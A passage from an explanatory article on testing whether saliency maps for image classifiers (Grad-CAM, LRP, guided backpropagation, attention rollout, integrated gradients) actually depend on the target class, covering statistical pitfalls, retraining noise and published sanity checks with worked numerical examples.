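A minority of blank maps can change the test's result. If 520 photographs have an agreement of 55% and another 280 score 0% because one map is blank, the signed-rank test gives a p-value of about 0.00004, even though the median is still 55%. The problem is again skewed scores, but here the skew has nothing to do with where the evidence for each class is. If the maps in the other photographs were identical, the result would be significant only if more than half of the sample had a blank map. Blank maps distorted the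 L2 distances that Deng and colleagues measured in much the same way.

Nearly blank maps cause a subtler error. If two maps each have only 1,000 pixels above zero, in different parts of the photograph, the program needs about 1,500 more from each map to make up the top 5%, and the remaining pixels all score zero. If it takes them in storage order, it picks the same pixels near the top of the picture for both maps. The agreement is then about 60%, although the highlighted areas don't overlap. A researcher can guard against both errors by reporting how many maps were blank or nearly blank, and by repeating the test without them.

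### The choice of the second class

High agreement between two classes' saliency maps may be correct when the classifier uses the same evidence for both, as it might for two breeds of dog. The test applies the same 50% threshold to every pair of classes, so its result depends on how often the runner-up is closely related to the top class. Such pairs are common in ImageNet, which contains more than a hundred dog breeds. If a perfectly accurate method had an agreement of 80% for related pairs and 10% for unrelated ones, it would fail on a sample made up mostly of related pairs and pass on a sample made up mostly of unrelated pairs.

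Low agreement can also arise simply because the runner-up class is not a serious candidate. When a network gives its top class a probability of 0.99, the runner-up may have a probability of 0.001 and rank second mostly because of noise, so its map can peak almost anywhere. The analysis should separate photographs with two serious candidates from those with only one, because only the former involve a close decision.

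### Twenty-four tests at once

The main table in the CASE paper contains 24 p-values, one for each combination of six methods and four networks. If all 24 medians were exactly 50% and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 71%.

Holm's correction keeps the probability of any false positive in the whole set below 5%, even when the tests use the same photographs. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24, the next smallest with 0.05/23 and so on, stopping at the first one above its limit. Thirteen of the 24 p-values are below 0.0001 and pass. The fourteenth, for Grad-CAM++ on ConvNeXt, fails because it is 0.0179 and its limit is 0.05/11, or about 0.0045. With the correction, the five existing methods pass in 9 of their 20 combinations instead of 10, and CASE still passes in all four.

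Multiple testing is thus a minor problem here. It would be a more serious mistake to conclude that one method is better than another because only the first passes. On ConvNeXt, Grad-CAM++ has a p-value of 0.0179 and plain Grad-CAM has 0.8734, but with 800 photographs, those values would mean that positive ranks made up about 46% of the total for Grad-CAM++ and 52% for Grad-CAM. To compare the methods directly, a researcher would subtract one agreement score from the other for each photograph and test the differences. Williamson and colleagues make paired comparisons between methods for the drop in the network's confidence after removing the top pixels, but not for agreement.

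### Retraining the network

A small p-value means that a new sample of photographs would probably give the same result on the same network, but the result might not hold for a new network. Training involves random choices, so two networks with the same design, data and accuracy can have different maps.

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), measured how different. For one of their experiments they trained 30 copies of the network ResNet18 on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The copies were almost equally accurate, between 87.4% and 89.1% on validation images. For each image they computed the average map $\mu$ over the 30 networks and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, then divided the overall size of one by that of the other:

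$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2}$$

A signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) below 1 means that the variation between networks is larger than the part they have in common. They did the same with two other networks, and these are some of their results on Imagenette:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| Plain gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
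| Integrated gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

SHAP scores each part of the image by its average effect when combined with different selections of the other parts. Of the methods Woerl and colleagues tried, only Grad-CAM had a ratio above 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the ratio fell to 0.816 even for top-layer Grad-CAM with VGG19.

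Grad-CAM's lead may be smaller than it looks. Its maps have no negative values, so their average can't cancel to zero, even when every network highlights a different place. Maps of random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of about 1.7. Woerl and colleagues also compared the maps by structural similarity and by eye, and top-layer Grad-CAM was still visibly steadier than the other methods. But in their examples, which they hand-picked for large variation, it also sometimes highlighted noticeably different regions in different networks.

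For the plain gradient, the ratio gives a rough idea of how similar the maps from two retrained networks would be. If the variation in the two networks is independent, the expected similarity, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same pattern, is approximately

$$\frac{\text{SNR}^2}{1+\text{SNR}^2}$$

With a ratio of 0.589, this correlation is about 0.26. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.461 between plain-gradient maps for the most and least likely class on a single network. This is only a hint that retraining the network changes the map more than switching to the least likely class does, because the two figures come from different networks and images, and perhaps from different ways of combining the colour channels. Still, it shows why a difference between classes should be compared with a noise floor, the amount of difference that retraining alone would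 produce.

Addressing most of the obvious causes of the noise doesn't remove it. When Woerl and colleagues trained another set of networks with a slower, more conventional procedure, the ratio for the plain gradient was 0.79, still below 1. In another comparison, giving all the networks the same starting weights raised the ratio from 0.694 to 0.830. That is also below 1, so the random order of the training images contributes too. In small test networks, extra layers increased the noise and extra filters per layer reduced it.

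Woerl and colleagues stress that this variation doesn't make the maps wrong. Two networks may recognise a dog by different features, and each map may correctly describe its own network. Whether the variation counts as noise depends on the claim. An engineer who wants to know how one deployed network tells "boxer" from "tiger cat" can ignore it. It matters to a pathologist who trains a network to learn which features of a tissue sample predict the outcome of a disease, because a network trained from a different random start might have used other features. It also matters to a researcher who claims that a method is class-sensitive on ResNets in general.

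The ImageNet results in the CASE paper come from one trained copy of each network, so the p-values can't support general claims about ResNet or VGG. The five DenseNets that Williamson and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 do provide some evidence about DenseNets in general. If each retrained network had an even chance of a median below 50%, all five would fall below it with probability 1/32, or about 0.03. That is the smallest p-value a sign test on five networks can give, however many images each one classifies. The test also covers only the amount of agreement, so all five networks could separate the classes but differ from one another in where they highlight each class.

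### A better design

The first improvement is to report the median agreement with an interval around it. The bootstrap is a convenient way to get this interval and doesn't require symmetric scores. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the photographs, allowing repeats, and records its median agreement. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of those medians form the interval.

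For the eight made-up photographs in the earlier worked example, the median was 33.5% and the signed-rank test gave a p-value of 0.027. The bootstrap interval runs from 20% to 55%, so the sample gives only a rough estimate of how much the maps overlap. If there were 800 photographs and the scores were roughly bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval would be about 4 points wide.

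A claim that two maps are "the same" needs a test of its own. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first decides how similar two maps must be to count as the same for practical purposes, say 90% agreement, and makes the null hypothesis "the median agreement is at most 90%". Rejecting that supports the claim that the maps are nearly identical. With the sign test and 800 photographs, at least 424 would have to score above 90%. (For measures that can differ in either direction, an equivalence test needs a limit on each side. Agreement can't exceed 100%, so one limit is enough.)

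Three imaginary methods, each tested on 800 photographs, show what this adds:

| Median agreement | 95% interval | Below 50%? | Nearly identical (above 90%)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 43% to 47% | Yes | No |
| 55% | 53% to 57% | No | No |
| 97% | 96% to 98% | No | Yes |

The test against 50% groups the second method with the third, although the second method's maps are much more like those of the first. Only the third method's maps can be called "nearly identical". The 90% limit is also a judgement, and the researcher should set it before seeing the results. One way to choose it is to shift the photograph by a pixel or two, recompute the map for the same class, and see how much the agreement drops when nothing relevant has changed.

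Comparing each target class with several others would largely solve the problem of related classes. For every photograph, the researcher could compute maps for the top class, the runner-up, a random class and the least likely class. If a method responds to the evidence, agreement should usually be highest for closely related classes and lower for unrelated ones. If agreement is 95% in every comparison, the runner-up's resemblance to the top class can't explain it. Comparisons from the same photograph are not independent, so the bootstrap should resample whole photographs, keeping all their scores together.

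The last comparison uses several copies of the network, retrained with different random seeds. For each photograph, the researcher measures how well the maps for two classes agree within the same network, and how well the maps for the same class agree between two networks. If agreement is 40% between classes and 80% between networks, changing the class alters the map much more than retraining does. If the figures are 40% and 42%, the two changes have about the same effect. The bootstrap must now resample networks as well as photographs, because 800 photographs on five networks are not 4,000 independent observations. A network with random weights, the randomised-model control, can serve as a further reference.

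Even this comparison can be too strict. Random variation in training may change the maps for both classes in the same way, so that each map varies from network to network but the difference between them does not. To check, the researcher can put both maps on the same scale, subtract the "tiger cat" map from the "boxer" map in each network, and calculate the signal-to-noise ratio of the differences across the networks. In a photograph of both animals, a high ratio would mean that the same areas score higher for "boxer" than for "tiger cat" in most of the networks, even if their individual maps look quite different.

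## Why do maps for different classes come out alike?

A network that can tell a boxer from a tiger cat must compute something different for the two classes. If their saliency maps look the same, the method has either lost that difference or hidden it behind a larger signal. The cause may be the score that the map explains, the way software handles negative values, or the rule used to propagate the score back to the pixels.

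### A score that every class shares

Each logit can be split into a part that is the same for every class and a part of its own:

$$S_c(x) = g(x) + h_c(x)$$

where $x$ is the photograph. Softmax cancels $g$, but the gradient of the logit is $\nabla g + \nabla h_c$, so a map of the logit includes the shared part in full.

A photograph with only three pixels shows how much this can matter. Suppose the gradient of $g$ is (10, 10, 0), the gradient of the "boxer" part is (1, 0, 0) and that of the "tiger cat" part is (0, 1, 0). The two logits then have gradients of (11, 10, 0) and (10, 11, 0). Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Here it is

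$$\frac{11\times 10 + 10\times 11 + 0\times 0}{\sqrt{221}\,\sqrt{221}} = \frac{220}{221} \approx 0.995$$

Both maps show two bright pixels and a dark one. But the choice between the classes depends on the difference between their logits, whose gradient is (1, −1, 0), so brightening the first pixel favours "boxer" and brightening the second favours "tiger cat".

The similarity comes entirely from the size of the shared part. With a shared gradient of (1, 1, 0), the cosine would be 0.8, and without a shared gradient it would be 0. Top-k agreement is less stable. In the example with the large shared part, it is 0% for the top pixel and 100% for the top two.

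Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that $g$ can be any function, so someone could give the logit gradients almost any appearance without changing any predictions. They conclude that the gradient of one logit is meaningless on its own. They then had to explain why the gradient maps of ordinary networks have some structure.

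The proposed explanation is that each logit also acts as a rough score for how typical the picture is of its class. In that case, the gradient shows which changes would make the picture more typical of that class. This could also explain the part that the maps share, since anything that makes a picture look more like a photograph in general would raise all the logits together.

To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with an extra penalty that pushed this implicit model of images closer to the real data. The gradient maps became more structured and more explanatory, although accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. Pushing the implicit model away from the data made the maps less structured and less explanatory. These results support their explanation of where the structure comes from, but don't show how large the shared part is in an ordinary network.

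In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) deliberately added the same term to every logit of a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. The term was ten times the sum of the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer. The altered network gives exactly the same probabilities as the original. But when they applied Grad-CAM to its logits, the maps for "soccer ball" and "maze" both highlighted the top left corner of a photograph. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change, and the one for "maze" still highlighted the lines drawn on the grass.

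The highlight in the demonstration is confined to the corner, which is odd. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, so the extra term should raise the weight of every activation map by the same amount and brighten any place with high total activation. The confined highlight suggests that their software kept the gradient at each position separate. Either way, the addition is the same for every class.

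Further training would not remove such a term. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so its gradient with respect to a term shared by all the logits is zero. Lerma and Lucas therefore think the problem could arise by accident as well as through tampering.

### Explaining the probability instead

The obvious remedy is to explain the probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive its gradient, which we can write as

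$$\nabla P_c = P_c\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_i P_i \nabla S_i\Big)$$

The sum is the probability-weighted average of the logits' gradients. Since $\nabla g$ appears once in the class's own gradient and once in this average, it cancels.

Suppose that "boxer" and "tiger cat" are the only classes in the three-pixel example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average gradient is (10.9, 10.1, 0). The formula gives (0.09, −0.09, 0) for "boxer" and (−0.09, 0.09, 0) for "tiger cat". The shared part is gone, and the two gradients are opposites.

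They are opposites in every two-class network. The probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one must lower the other by the same amount:

$$\nabla P_1 = -\nabla P_2 = P_1P_2\,(\nabla S_1 - \nabla S_2)$$

How similar the two maps look then depends entirely on what the software does with the signs:

| Values kept | "Boxer" map | "Tiger cat" map | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute | (0.09, 0.09, 0) | (0.09, 0.09, 0) | Identical |
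| Signed | (0.09, −0.09, 0) | (−0.09, 0.09, 0) | Correlation of −1 |
| Positive only | (0.09, 0, 0) | (0, 0.09, 0) | No overlap |

None of these comparisons shows what the network has learned, because they would come out the same for a network with random weights. The doctor-and-nurse network that Selvaraju and colleagues trained had only two classes, so if someone applied Grad-CAM to its probabilities, the "doctor" and "nurse" maps could never highlight the same spot. Even if the network relied on the face for both decisions, the face would have to be blank in one of the maps.

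With more than two classes, the gradients of all the probabilities still add up to zero, so the gradients for the top two classes are nearly opposite when those classes hold most of the probability. For example, if a network gives "boxer" 0.72, "tiger cat" 0.27 and "airliner" 0.01, and each logit depends on a different pixel with a gradient of 1, the probability gradients for "boxer" and "tiger cat" have a cosine of −0.999. A test that compares the two most likely classes, like the one in the CASE paper, would then be almost certain to find little overlap between positive-only maps of the probabilities. Anyone running such a test should use the logits, or at least state which score the maps explain.

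Papers often don't make clear whether they use the gradient of the logits or of the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas note that Grad-CAM's original description uses logits but that some published implementations use probabilities. A practical reason to prefer logits is that the probability gradient shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain. In a two-class network with probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001, the factor $P_1P_2$ in that gradient is about 0.0001.

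Lerma and Lucas also tried the logarithm of the probability. For Grad-CAM, the resulting maps were barely distinguishable from those of the probability itself. This is expected because $\nabla \log P_c = \nabla P_c / P_c$, so at a single photograph the two gradients differ only by a constant factor, which disappears when software rescales the map. The choice can matter for methods that combine gradients from several versions of the picture, because the factor differs between versions. Lerma and Lucas did see a difference for one such method.

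Neither logits nor probabilities give better maps in every comparison. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained networks to switch to a chosen class whenever a picture contained a trigger pattern, so they knew which pixels caused the switch. CAM-family methods tended to do better with probabilities, while integrated gradients and related methods did better with logits. Simple gradient methods did better with absolute values than with signed ones on all three datasets. Taking absolute values may help to find the trigger, but in a two-class network it would make the probability maps for the two classes identical.

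Yang and colleagues also found that the gap between logits and probabilities narrowed as the number of classes grew. They attribute this to softmax spreading probability over many classes. Another possible reason is that the probability gradient compares the target class with an average of the other classes, and when there are hundreds of them, their individual contributions may largely cancel.

### Rules that lose the class on the way back

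Some methods give similar maps even when the logits share nothing. The basic LRP rule counts both positive and negative contributions, but a popular variant counts only the positive ones. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) show in *When Explanations Lie* that deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation and this variant all use the $z^+$-rule.

Under this rule, each step back through a layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. The target class sets only the starting scores, which are zero for every other class. For a given photograph, the matrices are the same for every target class.

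Suppose a network has two classes and two pixels, and the matrix for every layer is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column is then the map for "boxer" and the second is the map for "tiger cat". With more layers, the maps are the columns of a higher power of $M$:

| Layers | "Boxer" map | "Tiger cat" map | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
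| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 4 | (41, 40) | (40, 41) | 0.9997 |

The difference between the two maps is (1, −1) at every depth, but the total score in each map grows from 3 to 81. After four layers, switching classes changes each pixel's score by only about one part in 40.

Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of non-negative matrices generally approach a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same column $c$. Such a matrix has the form $c\gamma^T$, where $\gamma$ is another list of numbers. If $v$ is the starting list for the target class, the map is

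$$c\gamma^T v = (\gamma^T v)\,c$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so changing the target class can change only the strength or sign of the map. The usual rescaling for display then removes differences in strength.

Geometrically, each new column is a sum of the old columns with positive weights, so it points between them, and the range of possible directions narrows from layer to layer. A layer with negative entries can widen the range again. For example, multiplying $M$ by the same matrix with its 1s changed to −1s gives the columns (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the cosine between columns drops from 0.8 to 0.

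The theorem assumes that the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Fully connected layers satisfy this. Convolutions with 1 by 1 filters don't mix positions, so they can only make the scores within each position converge. Larger filters overlap and gradually spread the effect across the grid. The last convolutional grid in ResNet50 is 7 by 7, so a few layers of 3 by 3 filters are enough to connect most of it.

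Sixt and colleagues tested whether this happens in real networks by comparing each photograph's map for the correct class with its map for a random class, using 200 ImageNet validation images. The structural similarity was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest, although shared blank areas can inflate this measure. In one example, the positive-only LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16 differed by a total of 0.000371 after rescaling to the range 0 to 1.

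They also measured the convergence directly. They replaced the scores at a late layer with two unrelated lists of random numbers, passed both back through the network and tracked the cosine similarity between them. The cosine reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified backward rules they tested. For positive-only LRP, the median was above 0.999999 even in a small six-layer network.

Several methods escape the problem:

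- Basic LRP doesn't converge, since it gives the same result as gradient times input in these networks and the true gradient includes negative weights.
- DeepLIFT, which explains how the output differs from the output for a reference picture, lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, it converged too.
- A version of LRP that gives negative contributions almost as much weight as positive ones converged less strongly on VGG-16. Its maps were rather noisy, and it still converged considerably on ResNet50.
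- Grad-CAM, occlusion and integrated gradients don't use modified backward rules, so this particular problem doesn't arise.

Mixing LRP rules only partly helps. Some researchers use basic LRP for the fully connected layers and the positive-weighted version for the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, changing the class can make whole regions brighter or darker, but Sixt and colleagues found that it can't bring out different details within a region. On ResNet50, the maps still converged across the whole picture.

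The theorem explains why Rebuffi and colleagues found such similar maps with excitation backpropagation, and why Deng and colleagues found them with deep Taylor decomposition. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed because most pictures in the standard datasets show a single object. A map that outlines a dog looks reasonable for "dog", and users rarely ask for the "airliner" map of the same picture.

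### Guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Guided backpropagation needs a separate explanation. Because it discards negative signals at every ReLU, its backward pass is not a fixed chain of matrices.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the photograph. They start with a small convolutional network with random weights. A filter responds to a patch of the picture only if its weights point in roughly the same direction as the patch's pixel values. If we multiply each of the many responding filters by a positive number and add them up, the parts that don't match the patch tend to cancel, and the sum looks like the patch.

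Suppose a patch has two pixels with values (1, 0), and the filters (2, 1), (2, −1), (1, 2) and (1, −2) respond to it. In the "boxer" logit, the first two filters have a weight of 1 and the last two have a weight of −1. In the "tiger cat" logit, the signs are reversed.

| Method | "Boxer" | "Tiger cat" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (4, 0) | (2, 0) |

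The plain gradients for the two classes are opposites because the logits depend on the filters in opposite ways. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, which leaves a copy of the patch for both classes. Real filters don't cancel so exactly, but Nie and colleagues prove that in a random network, the guided backpropagation result approaches the input picture as the number of filters grows, while the plain gradient approaches pure noise.

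After training, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the picture, because the early filters respond to edges but not to flat areas, and later layers filter out more of the background. Nie and colleagues also found that the incoming weights of different units in the first fully connected layer of a trained VGG-16 had very similar distributions. They infer that tracing any of these units back to the pixels gives almost the same picture. If so, how strongly a class relies on each unit has little effect on its map.

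In a test on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the L2 distance between maps for two random classes was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation, in both trained and random networks. When a photograph of a panda was altered slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat, the plain gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

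In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) try to explain guided backpropagation, positive-only LRP and deep Taylor decomposition with one theory. They argue that these rules all remove the parts of the backward signal that point away from the network's activations. The remaining signal matches each layer's activations more closely, which also improves the match at the layer below, until the final map resembles the input.

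As they replaced the ordinary gradient rule with one of these rules, layer by layer from the top of VGG-16, the cosine similarity between the map and the photograph rose steadily. The similarity rose more in random networks than in trained ones, as their theory predicts.

Zheng and colleagues disagree only slightly with Nie and colleagues over the mathematics. The earlier proof assumes that the random weights follow a bell curve, whereas Zheng and colleagues assume only that the weights favour no direction. They tested weights drawn from a ring, which favour no direction but don't follow a bell curve, and the maps matched the input about as well as before. The match was much poorer with weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, which favour some directions.

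Zheng and colleagues disagree with Sixt and colleagues about why the maps are alike. They object that the rank-one theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, even though guided backpropagation's maps behave in much the same way. They also take the theorem to mean that no change to the top layers' weights should affect the map. To test this, they deleted most of those weights, keeping only 0.25% of the input units in a fully connected layer. The maps lost much of their content, far more than they had when the weights were replaced with random ones.

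That experiment does not refute the theorem. Deleting nearly all the weights can create zero columns and stop the filters from overlapping, and the theorem either excludes those cases or weakens its conclusion for them. Sixt and colleagues also say that guided backpropagation fails in a different way and that their results agree with those of Nie and colleagues. The tests so far don't settle whether there are two causes or a single broader one.

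The accounts differ most over what the maps mean. Nie and colleagues consider guided backpropagation essentially unrelated to the network's decision. Zheng and colleagues think maps of this kind show the input information the network used, rather than an importance score for each pixel. This is partly right, because a trained network's maps do omit background that its higher layers don't respond to. But a map of everything that reached the higher layers is nearly the same for "boxer" and "tiger cat", so it can't explain why the network chose one of them.

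### Activation maps that respond to both classes

Grad-CAM can produce similar maps for different classes even without a modified backward rule. Rebuffi and colleagues explain why this happens at early layers. Grad-CAM gives each activation map a single averaged weight, so only the activation maps themselves can distinguish one location from another, and in early layers they respond to features such as edges, which both animals have.

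Suppose an activation map has a value of 1 on the outlines of both the dog and the cat. If its weight is 0.8 for "boxer" and 0.3 for "tiger cat", the "boxer" saliency map is brighter but has the same shape, and rescaling makes the two maps identical. The gradient may have been positive at the dog and negative at the cat, but averaging removes that difference.

Rebuffi and colleagues tested Grad-CAM at different layers of ResNet50 with a pointing test, which checks whether a map's brightest spot falls on an object of the target class. Grad-CAM did worse at every earlier layer than at the last convolutional one, and at most layers it did worse than always pointing at the centre of the picture. Methods that keep the gradient at each position separate don't have this limitation.

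### Attention maps without a target class

A vision transformer represents each patch of the photograph as a token, a list of numbers. Many versions add a class token, whose final value goes to the classifier. In every layer, each token takes in a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The attention weights in this average are positive and add up to 1.

Attention rollout combines these weights across layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the class token. It averages the parallel sets of weights ("heads") in each layer to get a matrix $A_l$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ because each token also keeps its own previous value, and multiplies the results for all $L$ layers:

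$$R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1, \qquad \hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)$$

The saliency map is the row of $R$ for the class token. The formula for $R$ doesn't include the target class, the logits, or the weights that turn the class token into logits. The "boxer" and "tiger cat" maps of one photograph are therefore identical, and a test of class sensitivity would always find 100% agreement. The map may still look convincing if the tokens on the main object receive the most attention.

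Rollout also multiplies matrices without negative entries, so it can converge as positive-only LRP does. If every $\hat{A}_l$ were the matrix $M$ above divided by 3, then after four layers each token would draw about 51% of its information from itself and 49% from the other, so the map would be blurred as well as the same for every class.

Class-specific methods use the gradient of the target logit. One common approach multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the logit with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads and then combines the layers much as rollout does. Suppose the class token gives a weight of 0.5 to a patch with the dog's head and 0.5 to a patch with the cat's fur. If the derivatives for these two patches are 0.8 and −0.3 for "boxer" and −0.2 and 0.9 for "tiger cat", the "boxer" map is (0.4, 0) and the "tiger cat" map is (0,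 0.45). Plain attention gives (0.5, 0.5) for both classes.

Here the target class changes the matrix at every layer, whereas in positive-only LRP it changes only the starting list. The product for each class may still converge, but the two classes may converge to different maps.

These methods still have the shared-score problem because they use the gradient of a logit. If a shared part of the logits added 3 to all four derivatives in the example, the maps would become (1.9, 1.35) and (1.4, 1.95). Their cosine would rise from 0 to about 0.95, even though the network's probabilities would not change.

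## Is a saliency map more than an edge or intensity detector?

An edge detector can outline a dog without using a classifier. If a saliency map shows the same outline, a viewer may think the outline explains why the network chose "boxer", even if the map would look the same whatever the network had learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by destroying what a network had learned and checking whether its maps changed.

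### Random weights and random labels

The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and recomputes the map for the same image. The cascading version randomises the final layer first, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the layer nearest the pixels. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. Another version randomises one layer at a time while the others keep their trained weights. The paper also tests smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing).

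Their second test shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7. They trained a new network on the shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of them right. It could only do this by memorising the images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. If its saliency maps matched those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps couldn't explain how the correctly trained network connects images with labels.

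They compared maps using structural similarity and two versions of Spearman correlation, one that keeps the signs of the scores and one that uses absolute values. A fourth measure compares edge directions in each small block of the two maps. To calibrate these measures, they compared plain-gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and all four measures averaged almost exactly zero.

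| Method | Random weights | Random training labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the map still covers most of the digit |

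Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, also hardly changed when the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to an X-ray from a competition to estimate children's ages from their bones. The maps from a trained Inception v4 network and from one with completely random weights were almost indistinguishable.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" concluded that some widely used methods are independent of the training data and the network's weights. This slightly overstates the result even for guided backpropagation, whose maps changed somewhat when the network was trained on random labels.

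Whether integrated gradients passes the randomisation test depends on whether the signs of its attributions are kept. In one example, a photographed bird remained recognisable in the map after several steps of randomisation, and the correlation between absolute values stayed high. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) cites a note by Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, who found that the method passes if the signs are kept.

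Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. On Inception v3, its structural similarity scores were among the highest, close to those of guided backpropagation. But Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often have large blank areas, which can inflate these scores, so the high scores may be weak evidence about whether the highlights moved.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector on several photographs and compared the results with saliency maps. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to the edge maps, and they also changed little when the network's weights were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, because the edges of a bird coincide with what a person would expect the network to use, so a map of them looks like an explanation.

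### Why an untrained network finds edges

Convolution can make edges appear in a saliency map even when the filters are untrained. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with one 3 by 3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a flat area they are all active or all inactive, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. At an edge only some are active, so the gradient can differ from that of the surrounding pixels.

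Suppose a row of pixels has the values 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, and a filter computes each pixel minus twice the next one. In the flat areas the responses are 3 − 6 = −3 and 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU replaces with zero. At the edge the response is 3 − 2 = 1. The output therefore depends only on the two pixels beside the edge, and the gradient is 0, 0, 1, −2, 0, 0. A filter that computes twice each pixel minus the next one would be active everywhere and would not mark the edge, but a layer with many random filters will usually have some of the first kind.

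Adebayo and colleagues only tentatively suggest that the same principle applies to deeper networks. But in a deep random network, the plain gradient looks mostly like noise, while guided backpropagation still recovers the picture for the reasons given earlier.

### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input multiplies a gradient by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients multiplies a gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and a reference value. Both methods therefore make the photograph itself part of the map.

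| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel value | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Gradient, random network | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Product, trained network | 0 | −0.2 | 0.9 | −2 |
| Product, random network | 0 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 1 |

The trained network is most sensitive to pixel 1, but that pixel scores zero because it is black. When the software takes absolute values, both product maps show two dark pixels and two bright ones, like the photograph.

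The effect is strongest when most of the picture is black, as in MNIST. Suppose a white digit covers 20% of the picture, and we multiply the picture by two unrelated sets of random gradients drawn from a bell curve. The signed products have a correlation of about zero. If we take absolute values, their Pearson correlation is about 0.58 and their Spearman correlation is about 0.98, because the same 80% of pixels tie for the lowest value in both maps. In a similar experiment with random gradients, Adebayo and colleagues found that the structure of the input dominated the product, especially for such sparse pictures.

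The same arithmetic applies if the two gradients are for the classes "boxer" and "tiger cat" in one network. Each map is its gradient multiplied by the same photograph, so the maps can look alike even if the gradients are unrelated.

The map follows each pixel's distance from the reference value, which may not be black. If the software rescales pixels to run from −1 to 1, a reference value of zero is mid-grey. Black and white areas can then both score highly, while mid-grey areas score near zero.

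In a linear model, the gradient is each pixel's weight, and multiplying it by the pixel's value gives the amount that pixel adds to the score. A black pixel, with a value of zero, adds nothing. A map that follows brightness may therefore be correct as a list of contributions, but its resemblance to the object doesn't show that the network has learned anything about the object.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect by running integrated gradients with and without the multiplication. As they randomized more of an Inception network's weights, the structural similarity to the original map was almost half as large without the multiplication. From the third randomization step on, the maps made without it looked random, while those made with it still showed the object. Spearman correlation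 was close to zero for both versions after the first step, so the choice of measure matters here too.

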